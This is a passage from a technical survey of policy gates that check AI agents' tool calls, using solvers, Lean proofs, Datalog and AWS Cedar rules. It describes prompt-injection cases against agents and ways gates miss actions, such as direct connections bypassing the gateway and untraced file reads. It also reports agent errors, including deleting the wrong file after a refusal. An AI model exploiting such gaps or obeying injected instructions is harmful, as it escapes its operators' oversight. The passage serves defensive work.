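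Yu and colleagues also replay their rules over recorded conversations of an agent that had no gate. They flag a rule for a tool if it would have blocked at least 90% of that tool's calls in successful runs. The faulty telecom rule from the previous section would have blocked 95.9%. In the deadlock, this test would probably flag only the rule on the first tool, because the recording contains the result of that tool's call, which satisfies the rule on the second tool.

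Another option is to check the agent's whole plan before any of it runs. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a model writes each plan as a flow chart of tool calls. Dafny, an automated program verifier, then checks that every call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it follows the policy. In one example, Dafny rejects a plan that cancels a flight booking without first checking whether the customer has already flown part of it.

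Under the bank's two rules, no plan that includes an identity check could pass. But bad planning by the model can also cause a rejection, and after a fixed number of retries SOTERIA continues with the best partly verified plan. To find the conflict, the team would have to notice that no plan for this kind of task ever passes. Across 207 tasks, SOTERIA's agents broke none of the formal rules with any of four models, and their task completion rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative, depending on the model and benchmark.

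### Searching short runs and proving something about all runs

Solvers can analyse sequences of calls in two ways, and the rule "at most one transfer" shows the difference. Suppose the gate keeps a log of the last 20 calls it allowed and blocks a transfer if the log already contains one. After one transfer and 20 balance lookups, the log no longer contains the transfer, so the gate would allow a second transfer as the 22nd call.

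A bounded search gives the solver a separate copy of the state for each step and connects the copies with the update function:

Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₕ₋₁, sₕ) ∧ Violation(sₕ)

*Start* describes the empty log, *Step* describes one call, and *Violation* means that two transfers have gone through. A solution is a complete run that breaks the rule. The solver finds no solution with a limit of 21 calls or fewer, but with a limit of 22 it finds the run with the lookups.

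An inductive proof has no such limit. It shows that a claim is true at the start and that if it is true before a call, it is still true afterwards. Suppose the team replaces the log with a flag D that the gate sets when it lets a transfer through and never clears. The claim "at most one transfer has gone through" is true, but the proof fails at first because the claim doesn't exclude a state in which one transfer has gone through and D is still false. That state can never occur, but the solver returns it as a counterexample because it would allow a second transfer.

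The team therefore has to prove the stronger claim that at most one transfer has gone through and that D is true exactly when one has. This holds at the start. A lookup changes nothing. A transfer goes through only if D is false, so it must be the first one, and afterwards D is true. So the claim holds after any number of calls.

| Method | Log of the last 20 calls | Permanent flag |
|---|---|---|
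| search up to 10 calls | finds nothing | finds nothing |
| search up to 22 calls | finds the second transfer | finds nothing |
| induction on "at most one transfer" | fails | fails |
| induction on the stronger claim | fails | succeeds |

A failed induction can mean that the rule is wrong or that the claim is too weak. A violation found by a bounded search is a real fault, provided the model of the tools is right. For a gate whose state consists of *k* flags, a long enough bounded search that finds no violation also proves the claim. The gate has only 2ᵏ states, and the shortest path to any of them never repeats a state, so it takes at most 2ᵏ − 1 steps.

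A rule set that blocks everything also satisfies "at most one transfer", so proving this kind of claim doesn't rule out a deadlock. The team should also have the solver look for a run in which a transfer goes through.

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) aims to turn company manuals into tests for agents, and uses bounded search to compare two descriptions of the same procedure. A language model writes the two separately. The first is a set of checks for a particular scenario, for instance that the agent must look at the inventory before it assigns someone to fetch an item from the warehouse. The second describes which calls the manual permits in each state and what they change. An SMT solver then looks for a run, up to a chosen length, that passes all the checks but breaks the second description, or that follows the second description but fails a check. Finding either one triggers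 an automatic repair, and a person steps in only if the automatic repairs fail.

A clean result means the two descriptions don't disagree in these ways within the chosen length. Both could still be wrong in the same way, since a model wrote them from the same passage. Anand and colleagues produced 285 tasks in six domains from manuals, the longest over 50 pages. This shows that the method can handle long documents, but not how many faulty checks remain.

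### Proofs that cover runs of any length

Tether, the system that Sistla and colleagues built, applies induction to data that moves between files. Its state consists of a label for each file or website, a label for what the agent has read, and the agent's privilege level. Each of 11 basic actions has a rule for updating this state. Copying, for example, gives the new file a label at least as high as the original's. In the inventory example, the report becomes "Sensitive" when the agent copies the inventory over it, and a single rule that allows only "Public" files to be uploaded blocks the second upload. The label carries over through any number of intermediate copies. Sistla and colleagues contrast this with rules over a list of past events, which have to spell out each step and so cover only a fixed number of steps.

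Tether finds out what a command does by running it in a disposable layer over the file system, recording its requests to the operating system and holding back its network traffic. It makes the changes permanent only if the rules allow every action. This avoids the earlier problem that a command's text doesn't determine its effects. To be cautious, Tether treats a script that reads one file and then writes another as having moved data between them.

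The proofs are in Lean, the language that AWS used for Cedar's compiler. They show, among other things, that the order of the rules doesn't matter, that a blocked action leaves the state unchanged and that required rules can't be bypassed. Users can also state their own requirements, such as "no network access after reading a sensitive file", and prove that a policy meets them. All these proofs assume that the operating system, the recording of system calls and the step that infers actions from those calls are correct. Sistla and colleagues tested the inference step with random inputs, which gives weaker evidence than a proof.

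Tether's evaluation used 344 attacks and 1,590 harmless runs from two benchmarks. Tether blocked every attack in scope and wrongly stopped 2.3% of the harmless in-scope runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. The scope excludes attacks that work through databases or background programs that Tether doesn't trace, and attacks that break no rule about data flow, so the perfect score applies only to attacks that its model can represent.

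Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of LeanGuard's rules separately from the program that evaluates them, using a temporal logic (a logic for statements about sequences of events). Their main theorem is that, for every possible history, the program allows a call exactly when the history satisfies that definition and no rule produces an error. The rules are themselves Lean programs, so a team can prove further theorems about the code that runs. The main theorem alone doesn't show that any two rules are compatible. It also assumes that every consequential call passes through the gate and that the gate receives correct data about the outside world.

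On τ²-bench, agents made at least 33 data-changing calls that the formal rules forbid when they ran without LeanGuard, and none with it, as the theorem guarantees. Of 1,702 calls that LeanGuard blocked, 411 lacked a required earlier step, usually because the agent hadn't authenticated the customer or looked at the record. These calls were valid in the current state, so only a rule about history could catch them. But 164 of the 411 broke no rules except two that are stricter than the benchmark's policy, one of which appears to limit how often an agent can modify an order.

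### Recursive rules and what the gate must observe

FORGE, whose Datalog rules appeared in the previous section, stores its state as a graph. Each message, call and result is a node, and an arrow leads from one event to another that may depend on it. Two rules define what counts as tainted:

- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input.
- An event is tainted if it depends on a tainted event.

The second rule is recursive (it uses "tainted" to define "tainted"), so it covers chains of any length. With several agents, the graph also separates events that may have influenced an email from events that only happened earlier. With a single agent, the difference is small because FORGE links each message to everything the model had received.

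FORGE can always compute a decision for one recorded run, because the graph is finite. Analysing the rules before deployment means reasoning about every possible graph. Palumbo and colleagues list four offline checks: whether allow and deny rules contradict each other, whether a rule is redundant, whether a more general rule subsumes it, and under what conditions a sensitive action can go through. For example, if someone adds "deny any outside email that contains a secret", this rule subsumes the existing one that also requires taint. A checker can establish this without modelling how a secret spreads through the graph, because the new rule has fewer conditions.

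If two rules define "contains a secret" through different recursive rules, the checker may have to compare chains of unlimited length. No procedure can do that for all Datalog programs, so Palumbo and colleagues state that the checks aren't always complete for fully recursive policies. Yu and colleagues note that they report no figures on how often the checks find a fault.

FORGE guarantees at run time that an action never executes if the policy denies it, provided that the gate intercepts every relevant action and receives correct facts about events and their dependencies. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) shows how easily another system can fail to record an action. Strands Box, AWS's open-source sandbox for agents, sends shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints that share one event history. A rule can therefore block web requests after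 the agent has read customer data, however it read the data. But if the team grants the agent direct access to a file, the history doesn't record reads of that file. Reading customer data from it would then not trigger the rule, even though the rule's logic is correct.

The measured benefits and costs vary widely between tests:

| System and benchmark | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
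| FORGE, AgentDojo | successful attacks | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| FORGE, AgentDojo | ordinary tasks completed | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, τ²-bench airline | tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| FORGE, τ²-bench retail | tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| LeanGuard, DTap | successful direct attacks | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| LeanGuard, DTap | ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| LeanGuard, τ²-bench | tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |

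The completion rate for ordinary tasks fell steeply on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, largely because the permissions Sankar and colleagues chose for the test let the agent read data but never change it. The rate stayed the same in the telecom part, where the ordinary tasks require no changes.

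## Filter rules and plain-language rules whose conditions a model judges

A program can read a refund amount or count earlier transfers, but judging whether a message is violent or a customer is complaining takes a classifier or a language model. A solver can still check the logic of rules that use such judgments. Its proofs cover every combination of answers the model might give, but they don't show that an answer is right or that the model would give the same answer again.

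### Content filters inside Cedar rules

Since June 2026, rules on AWS's gateway for agents have been able to use the company's content filters, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). The rule against violent prompts from the first section works this way. With the identifiers shortened, it looks like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"invoke_agent", resource)
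when guardrails {
  BedrockGuardrails::ContentFilter(["VIOLENCE"], [context.input.prompt])
    ["VIOLENCE"].confidenceScore.greaterThan(decimal("0.2"))
};
```

The gateway sends the prompt to the filter, which returns a score between 0 and 1. Other filters look for attempts to manipulate the model and for sensitive data such as email addresses. In Dogwood, the Cedar extension described in the previous section, AWS lets a single rule combine a filter's score with conditions on earlier calls.

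A solver can treat the score as an ordinary number. If one rule forbids prompts that score above 0.2 and another forbids those above 0.7, the second is redundant, provided both rules use the same score. But the filter may give the same prompt different scores on different runs. Classmethod sent one violent Japanese sentence to a model behind the gateway four times, and the rule blocked it three times, probably because the score was close to the limit.

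A consistency check can't determine the right limit either. In the gateway's log-only mode, a team can count the false alarms and misses at several limits before choosing one. An example in AWS's documentation uses this mode with a limit of 0.7 and switches off the logical analysis when adding the rule.

A filter may also fail to return a score. Speakeasy's product has a model judge messages and tool calls against plain-language rules. According to Speakeasy's *Guardrails*, customers can choose whether a failure of this model lets the message through or counts as a match. In Classmethod's test, AWS's gateway denied the request when the filter returned no score, whereas Cedar skips an ordinary forbid rule that produces an error.

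Classmethod discovered this with a single rule that covered two language models, one hosted by AWS and one by Microsoft. The gateway accepted the rule but blocked every request to Microsoft's model, even harmless ones, because it couldn't find the text to evaluate. A separate rule for each model worked correctly. A solver would report the two versions as equivalent, since a rule for "A or B" matches the same requests as a rule for A and a rule for B.

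Besides permit and forbid, the gateway has a third effect, `suppressOutput`, which withholds the result of a call, for instance if the result contains an email address. The call has already run by then, so suppressing its output protects against a leak but can't undo an action such as a refund. A checker therefore shouldn't treat a `suppressOutput` rule as a substitute for a forbid rule.

### Two opposites that both come out true

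Suppose a shop's agent answers routine questions by itself and leaves complaints to the staff. The default decision is to deny, and the agent has two rules:

- Allow `send_reply` if the message is a routine question (Q).
- Deny `send_reply` if the message is a complaint (K).

The author thinks of Q and K as opposites and gives the checker the fact that exactly one of them is true of each message. Q ∧ K then has no solution, so the checker reports that the rules don't conflict. Using the tests for deny-overrides, it also reports that the deny rule is redundant, because no allow rule permits a complaint.

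A customer then writes, "Where is my parcel? This is the third time I've asked." A model judges the two conditions separately, using a probability cut-off of 0.5. It gives 0.8 for "routine question" and 0.7 for "complaint", so both count as true and the rules conflict after all.

| Q | K | Possible, according to the author? | Decision with both rules | Decision without the deny rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
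| 0 | 0 | no | deny | deny |
| 0 | 1 | yes | deny | deny |
| 1 | 0 | yes | allow | allow |
| 1 | 1 | **no** | **deny** | **allow** |

Deny-overrides still produces a safe result here if both rules are in place. If the team has deleted the "redundant" deny rule, the agent answers the complaint by itself. The proof was correct for the facts the checker had, but the rules depend on a model's answers about messages, and the author's fact covered only the messages themselves. The combination in the last row could therefore occur, even though it was treated as a don't-care.

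One fix is to ask the model only whether the message is a complaint and write the rules with K and ¬K. If the gate calls the model once and uses the answer for both rules, K and ¬K can't both be true, even when the model is wrong. If each rule triggers its own call, the answers can differ, as they did for the Japanese sentence.

Another is to have the model choose one category from a fixed list. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* recommends this for categories that exclude each other, such as types of leave, because several yes-or-no variables could be true at once. It warns against using a list for properties that can occur together, since a customer who is both a veteran and a teacher, for example, would have to be classified as only one.

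The parcel message is arguably both a question and a complaint, so a list would hide the problem here. Leaving out the fact about opposites would be better, because the checker then reports the conflict and the team can decide which rule should take precedence.

### One Boolean expression for each tool

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a "decision gate" that checks an agent's tool calls before they change any data. Claude Opus 4.6 prepares the checks from the written policy and the tool schemas. For each tool that changes data, it writes a list of yes-or-no questions and a Boolean expression that is true when the call is allowed. It also writes a program that uses the results of earlier calls to handle arithmetic and dates.

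During a conversation, a smaller model called Kev answers the questions with probabilities. If the program finds a violation or the expression is false, the gate returns the call to the agent with an explanation. The agent can revise a call twice, and after that the gate lets the next attempt through unchecked.

The expression for cancelling a flight joins eight questions with *and*: whether the agent has the user's ID, the right reservation number, the reservation's details and the reason for cancelling; whether no part of the trip has been flown; whether at least one ground for cancellation applies; and whether the user requested and confirmed the cancellation. If the eight answers are independent, the truth table has 256 rows and the expression is true in one of them. It is neither a tautology nor a contradiction, and it contains no unnecessary atom.

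The airline's policy accepts any of four grounds for cancellation. It is easy to confuse *and* with *or* in this part of the policy. Opus wrote separate questions about the grounds, but its expression uses a single summary question instead. The *or* is therefore in the wording of a question that Kev judges, where a minimiser can't check it.

Quine–McCluskey or a SAT solver could still run several checks on the expressions for all the tools:

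| Check | What a finding would mean |
|---|---|
| the expression is always true | Kev's answers never stop a call |
| the expression is always false | the gate returns every call until the agent has used up its revisions |
| a question is missing from the minimised form | Kev's answer to it makes no difference |
| the minimised form contains *not* | doubt about that question counts against the call |

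The last check matters because JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if Kev assigns "yes" a probability of 0.05 or less, and counts every other answer as "yes". This normally lets the call through in doubtful cases. But if an expression contained "not: the user has declined the change" and Kev assigned a probability of 0.3 to the user having declined, the answer would count as "yes" and the gate would return the call. In doubtful cases, the answers to two opposite questions also both count as "yes", as happened with Q and K in the shop.

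The team should run the checks again after JevAct has filtered the questions. It drops any question for which Kev confidently reports a violation in more than 10% of a tool's logged calls, on the assumption that real violations are rarer than that. This removed 17 of the 86 airline questions and 5 of the 75 for telecom. A dropped question counts as "yes" in the expression, with different effects depending on its position:

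- After *and*, one requirement disappears.
- In a group joined by *or*, the whole group becomes true. If the four grounds for cancellation were separate atoms, dropping the one about insurance would make every reservation eligible.
- After *not*, that part becomes false, which could make the whole expression false for every call.

A logically redundant question can still catch errors when a model supplies the answers. If the tool results show that no part of the trip has been flown, the agent must have retrieved the reservation, so a minimiser given this fact would drop the question about retrieval. But Kev answers the two questions separately, so if it wrongly answers "yes" to one, its answer to the other may still reveal the missing step. The extra question can also cause false alarms. If Kev wrongly gave a confident "no" to each of eight questions 1% of the time, and these errors were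 independent, the gate would return almost 8% of correct calls.

*Think Before You Act* also shows how much depends on the model that answers. The same questions, with the same cut-off, were put to three sizes of Kev for 260 airline calls that people or programs had already labelled as correct or incorrect:

| Model | Incorrect calls flagged (of 101) | Correct calls flagged (of 159) |
|---|---|---|
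| Kev-27B | 32 | 2 |
| Kev-9B | 10 | 1 |
| Kev-0.8B | 0 | 0 |

A logical check of the expressions would give the same result for all three models, even though the smallest one flagged nothing. Part of the difference between the models comes from the cut-off, which suited the largest one. With a cut-off of 0.10, Kev-9B flagged 18 incorrect calls and 2 correct ones. Even a perfect judge would have missed 42 of the 101 incorrect calls. The questions check whether a call follows the policy, and those 42 were wrong because they didn't match what the user had asked for.

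In a single trial of 50 tasks with GPT-4.1 as the airline agent, the full gate raised the success rate from 50.0% to 72.0%. The programs alone raised it to 68.0%, and Kev's questions alone to 57.1%. The trial is too small for precise comparisons, but the results suggest that conditions a program can compute shouldn't be left to a model.

### Automated Reasoning checks on a chatbot's answers

AWS also offers a service that applies an SMT solver to text. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes how it tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written rules. A team uploads a document, such as a staff handbook, and language models extract variables and rules from it. One rule in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* states that full-time employees with more than 12 months of service are eligible for parental leave:

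```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

The arrow means "if … then". The service also produces a "fidelity report", which links each rule to the sentences that support it and scores how completely and accurately the rules represent the document.

When the chatbot answers a question, several language models independently translate the exchange into the policy's variables. If a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks whether they are eligible for parental leave and the chatbot says yes, the translation has two premises, `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and one claim, `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`. The confidence score is the share of models whose translations mean the same thing. If too few agree, the service reports the translation as ambiguous.

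The models can all agree on a wrong translation because they read the same variable descriptions. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives the example of "2 years" becoming `tenureMonths = 2` because the variable's description didn't explain the unit.

The solver then compares the translation with the rules. With R for all the rules joined by *and*, P for the premises and C for the claim, the four main results correspond to two questions for the solver:

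| Result | Can R ∧ P ∧ C be true? | Can R ∧ P ∧ ¬C be true? |
|---|---|---|
| `VALID` | yes | no |
| `INVALID` | no | yes |
| `SATISFIABLE` | yes | yes |
| `IMPOSSIBLE` | no | no |

The answer about parental leave is `VALID`, because under the rule this employee must be eligible. `SATISFIABLE` means the claim depends on something the exchange doesn't mention. `IMPOSSIBLE` means the premises contradict each other or the rules.

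These rules have no effects such as allow or deny, and none takes precedence over another. All of them have to hold at once, so they can't express an exception the way a deny rule does. AWS gives this example of a conflict:

- If an employee is full-time, the employee is eligible for leave.
- If an employee has six months of service or less, the employee is not eligible for leave.

A solver that only tested whether both rules can hold would miss the conflict, because both hold for a full-time employee with three years of service. But together they imply that no full-time employee has six months of service or less, which is false as soon as the company hires a full-time employee. To find the conflict, a checker must look for a case that meets both rules' conditions and leads to opposite conclusions. The service lists such rules in a "quality report" after each build, and a question about a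 new full-time employee returns `IMPOSSIBLE`.

AWS suggests merging the two rules into "full-time employees with more than six months of service are eligible". This removes the conflict but also the statement that newer employees aren't eligible. If the chatbot then told a full-time employee with three months of service that she could take leave, the result would be `SATISFIABLE` instead of `INVALID`. Keeping the second rule alongside the merged one restores the `INVALID` result without bringing back the conflict, since nobody has both more and less than six months of service.

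Other advice on the same page has the opposite problem. If a policy makes all full-time employees eligible but should require more than 12 months of service, AWS suggests adding a rule that those with 12 months or less are not eligible. Unless the team also narrows the old rule, the two rules will conflict in the way just described.

The quality report covers fewer faults than the checks in earlier sections. The contents listed in AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyDefinitionQualityReport* include rules that may conflict, unused variables and groups of rules that share no variables, but there is no entry for redundant rules or rules that are always true. A solver could show that a rule is redundant by proving that the other rules can't all hold while it is false.

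Two variables for the same thing can cause errors in both the translation and the solver's results. If the models extract `tenureMonths` from one page and `monthsOfService` from another, the solver treats them as unrelated numbers. A rule that grants leave to employees with more than 12 `tenureMonths` then appears to conflict with one that refuses it to employees with 12 `monthsOfService` or fewer, although no employee meets both conditions. AWS recommends merging such variables.

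The service works in what AWS calls "detect mode": it returns findings but never blocks an answer. The application decides whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information. The service doesn't detect prompt injection.

A `VALID` result covers only what the variables can express. In AWS's example, a student writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the result may be `VALID`. The service will probably list the fake note as an untranslated premise, so an application should treat such premises as a warning.

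The 99% figure in the title of AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) comes from the vendor and is an upper limit for the service as a whole. Accuracy for a particular company depends on its document and its variable descriptions. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) reports that in June 2026 AWS added workflows that help improve a policy automatically, including one for customers who have written tests in plain language.

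### Contradictions in rules left in prose

Many of an agent's instructions remain ordinary sentences in a prompt, with no variables or formulas for a solver to check. A team can ask a language model to look for contradictions in them, and a test on privacy policies gives some idea of what to expect. Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, searched the policies of ten popular apps, 1,956 sentences in total.

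Two specialised tools that predate large language models found no real contradictions. PolicyLint reported five, all false and all in the policy of the shopping app Shein. Poligraph, which filters PolicyLint's results, correctly removed all five.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did find real contradictions, among many false ones. Each model received either a short prompt or a detailed one that defined what counts as a contradiction. The table shows the share of reported contradictions that two of the researchers accepted as real:

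| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.1% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.1% | 25.0% |

Even in the best case, almost three of every four reported contradictions were false alarms. The definition helped mainly by reducing false alarms. GPT-5.2 reported 44 contradictions with the short prompt, which works out to four real ones, and 19 with the detailed prompt, which works out to five. One false alarm concerned WhatsApp's policy, which names an Irish company as the provider for European users and an American one as the contact for privacy questions.

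The four combinations of model and prompt together found 18 real contradictions, but 15 of these were each found by only one combination. Running several prompts therefore finds more contradictions, but also produces more false alarms to read. Aryal and colleagues had no complete list of the contradictions in the ten policies, so the number that all four combinations missed is unknown. Newer models may do better than these two, which were current in January 2026.

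The results may not carry over directly to prompts for agents, because a privacy policy describes what a company does, while a prompt gives instructions. The test also covered only conflicts between two statements, not those among three or more, which can occur in prompts too.

It can also be unclear whether two sentences contradict each other. One sentence in TikTok's policy rules out sharing personal information for a particular kind of targeted advertising, while another allows sharing with business partners for purposes that include advertising. Aryal and colleagues counted this as a real contradiction because "advertising" might include the excluded kind. Under deny-overrides, the two sentences would be a general permission and an exception to it. A team that finds such a pair in an agent's prompt could write both sentences as rules with explicit atoms and effects. It would then have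 to decide what "advertising" covers and which sentence takes precedence.

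## Faults that consistency checks do not find

The checks in the earlier sections compare rules only with each other, with tool descriptions and with supplied facts, so a rule set can pass every check and still not do what its author wanted.

### Three consistent rules with the wrong result

Suppose an online shop gives its agent this policy: "Refunds under $500 are fine, and larger ones need a manager's approval. Always check whether the parcel has come back before you pay." Let S mean that the refund is under $500, M that a manager has approved it and P that the parcel has come back. The default decision is to deny, deny rules override allow rules, and a language model writes three rules:

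- Allow S.
- Allow M.
- Deny P.

The last rule should have been "deny ¬P". As it stands, the agent pays customers who have kept the goods and turns away those who have sent them back. Yet each condition can be true and can be false, and deleting any rule would change some decisions:

| Rule | A refund whose outcome depends on the rule |
|---|---|
| Allow S | $80, no approval, parcel not back |
| Allow M | $900, approved, parcel not back |
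| Deny P | $80, no approval, parcel back |

The set therefore contains no tautology, contradiction or redundant rule. The deny rule conflicts with both allow rules, but the correct deny rule would too, because it is meant to be an exception to them.

More checks of the same kind wouldn't help. P occurs in only one rule, so replacing P with ¬P just swaps the names of the two cases. As long as the three atoms are independent, each formula the checker tests has a solution for the wrong set exactly when the matching formula has one for the correct set, so the checker's findings are the same for both.

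### Where the blind spots come from

NOMOS, a compiler built by Yu and colleagues, produced a real counterpart to the parcel rule. In the telecom domain of τ²-bench, the policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. NOMOS turned this into a rule that blocks payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time they are legitimate. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in recorded runs where the agent completed its task.

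A faithful translation can also change a rule's effect. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a Windows rule that protects a folder through the variable `%windir%`. Variable names are case-sensitive on Linux but not on Windows, so the same rule on Linux may protect a different path or none.

A consistency checker examines only rules, so it cannot detect a policy clause that was never turned into one. NOMOS extracted candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Some of the other sections may contain nothing that a rule about tool calls could enforce. But NOMOS lets a call through when no rule blocks it, so an omitted clause causes no errors or complaints.

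Such a gap initially went unnoticed for two retail clauses. One restricts refunds to the original payment method or a gift card, and the other forbids exchanging an item for an identical one. The generated rules covered neither clause, and the hand-written rules that Yu and colleagues used to count violations missed some cases of both. They found the gap when they had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge 160 calls and checked the disagreements against the transcripts. After they added both clauses to the hand-written rules, the retail agent's measured violation rate under NOMOS rose from 3.3% to the 6.9% given earlier.

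Some clauses are hard to express as conditions on a call. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that most of the requirements a model generated from the airline policy are procedural. For instance, one requires that the user confirmed after seeing the full summary, and a check of the call's arguments can't establish whether that happened.

A generated rule can also omit a condition that the policy text states. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes a program that sends a rule back to the model if the policy text contains a phrase such as "their own records" but the rule has no condition about ownership. The program does the same for status words such as "pending". It can find a missing condition that a solver would not, but only for these kinds of wording.

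An atom may mean less than its name suggests. In the AgentDojo tests of NOMOS, one rule was meant to block changes that the user had not requested. The program behind its atom, `action_requested_by_user`, didn't compare the change with the request. It treated any change except a payment as requested if the user's messages contained a verb such as "update" or pointed the agent to a document to act on.

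In one travel task, the user asked for an email, and an injected instruction made the agent also create a calendar event for a hotel booking. The gate allowed the event because the user had asked for some change. In a harmless run, the gate blocked a legitimate event because the user had asked the agent to "add" it, and "add" wasn't on the gate's list of verbs.

Another atom, which checked whether the user had named the target of a call, failed when a user asked the agent to delete file 11. The gate refused, and the agent then deleted file 1. The gate allowed this because the number 1 appeared in the request, though only as the number of a list item. Models that judge atoms can make such mistakes too, as in the previous section, but these faults were in ordinary deterministic programs.

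Rules also depend on tools doing only what they are described as doing. Suppose a rule lets an agent use a file reader inside the project folder, but the reader secretly sends each file to an outside server. Every call satisfies the rule, and the leak happens inside the tool after the gate has allowed it to run.

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, tested ways to detect such tools. They took eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants of real open-source tools that kept the original functions and descriptions. Their system gathers evidence at four levels:

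1. It reads the tool's description.
2. It records the tool's requests to the operating system.
3. It runs the tool in a mock environment and observes the effects.
4. It analyses the source code.

A set of logical rules then decides whether to admit the tool. With the first three levels, the rules reached 88% accuracy on the 16 tools. Using the source code revealed more risky behaviour but also led the system to block more harmless tools with broad capabilities. Sixteen tools are too few to estimate an error rate reliably, but the test shows why a checker that accepts the tool schema without verifying it can't rule out this fault.

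Finally, an action may never reach the checkpoint. According to AWS's *Policy Overview*, the service evaluates calls that pass through its gateway. If a developer also gives the agent a direct connection to the payment system, a rule on the gateway can't stop a refund over that connection. Some harmful actions involve no tool call. In the travel tests of NOMOS, four of the five attacks that still succeeded only required the agent to recommend a certain place in its answer. A rule on tool calls can't prevent that, though a text filter might.

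### Replaying rules over recorded runs

Yu and colleagues replay recordings made without a gate and test each pairing of a rule with a tool separately. They flag a pairing if the rule would have blocked at least 90% of the tool's calls in successful runs. The replay also updates the gate's facts as it proceeds, so a user's confirmation of one change doesn't cover the next.

These are the results for the two telecom pairings and for the airline and retail tools with the highest shares:

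| Domain | Tool | Calls blocked in successful runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| telecom | send a payment request | 47 of 49 (95.9%) | yes |
| telecom | resume a line | 0 of 44 (0%) | no |
| airline | book a flight | 5 of 6 (83.3%) | no |
| airline | change flights | 31 of 43 (72.1%) | no |
| retail | cancel a pending order | 12 of 38 (31.6%) | no |

Both telecom results come from the same rule about overdue bills. The rule makes sense for resuming a line and is wrong only for payment requests, so deleting it entirely would have removed a useful restriction. The mistake would also have had a large effect, because 49 of the 96 successful telecom runs included a payment request.

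Yu and colleagues set the threshold at 90% because their one known faulty pairing blocked 47 of 49 calls, and a check that flagged only pairings blocking every call would have missed it. There is no second case to show how well the threshold separates faulty rules from strict ones.

A flag is a reason to review a rule, and the absence of a flag is weak evidence that the rule is correct. As in the medical replays, the recorded agent can't respond to a block. In most of the blocked airline calls, the agent had made a second change on a single confirmation, and a live agent could have asked for another. The successful runs included only six bookings, so one more blocked call would have raised the blocked share from 83.3% to 100% and flagged a rule that works as intended.

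A successful run may also contain calls that the policy forbids. Of the 239 retail runs that completed their task without a gate, 52 included at least one violation. A rule that blocked those calls would be correct, but the replay would count the blocks as errors. The replay also cannot test the rules for a tool that was never called in the successful runs, such as the airline's tool for sending certificates.

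The replay also checks only for rules that block too much. NOMOS can't use it to find a missing clause or a rule that never applies, because neither blocks anything.

### A mistake that both rule sets shared

A consistency check can miss a rule that is wrong only some of the time. The airline's policy states that "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", and NOMOS turned this into a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights whenever the ticket is basic economy. Passengers use the same tool to change cabin, so the rule also blocks upgrades, which the policy allows for basic economy passengers as long as their flights stay the same.

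In the successful recorded runs, the rule blocked 15 calls, all of which would have changed only the cabin. At least four of these refusals were wrong. For the other 11, the model that judged the calls objected on grounds that the rules don't cover, such as how the agent had presented the price difference.

Yu and colleagues also compared the generated rules with their hand-written ones. On the airline recordings, the hand-written rules blocked all 228 calls that the generated rules blocked. The generated rules therefore had perfect precision measured against the hand-written set, but both sets tie the same condition to the same tool and so contain the same mistake. Agreement between two rule sets is weak evidence that they are correct when both could rest on the same misreading of the policy.

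The mistake also affected the measurements. Of the 234 violations counted for the airline agent without a gate, 10 were cabin changes that broke no other clause in the hand-written set. Removing them lowers the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 63.5%, so the main result hardly changes.

*Scanning the Harness* (2026) reports a similar experience with a scanner for coding agents' settings. The scanner found an unpinned package (one with no fixed version) or broad advance approval to run commands in 409 of 2,660 published setups. A mechanical audit had confirmed some of the scanner's original results, but even those counts changed after a correction to how the scanner treated a documented exception in the permission rules.

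### What other tests can catch

Several other methods compare the rules with something outside them:

| Method | Faults it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| replay | rules that block legitimate calls | missing rules, tools not used in the recording |
| log-only deployment | rules that block legitimate calls in current traffic | missing rules, unless someone reviews the allowed calls |
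| stated invariants and a solver | any modelled request that breaks a stated requirement | unstated requirements, misleading atoms |
| mutation tests | gaps in the team's tests | faults in the rules themselves |
| independent scenarios | reversed rules, missing clauses, wrong scope | situations nobody thought of |
| human review of counterexamples | reversed rules, wrong scope | misleading atoms, cases the solver doesn't show |

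The gateway's log-only mode covers new kinds of requests that an old recording lacks. Like replay, it does not test how the agent reacts to a refusal. It also lets harmful calls through during the trial.

An invariant is a requirement that must hold for every request, such as "a refund under $500 for a returned parcel must go through". A solver would find that the shop's three rules violate this invariant, but it can only find violations of the invariants it is given. AutoCedar, the system by Vatsa and colleagues, creates checks only for actions that the requirements allow or restrict, so if the model added a rule permitting some other action, no floor or ceiling would reject it.

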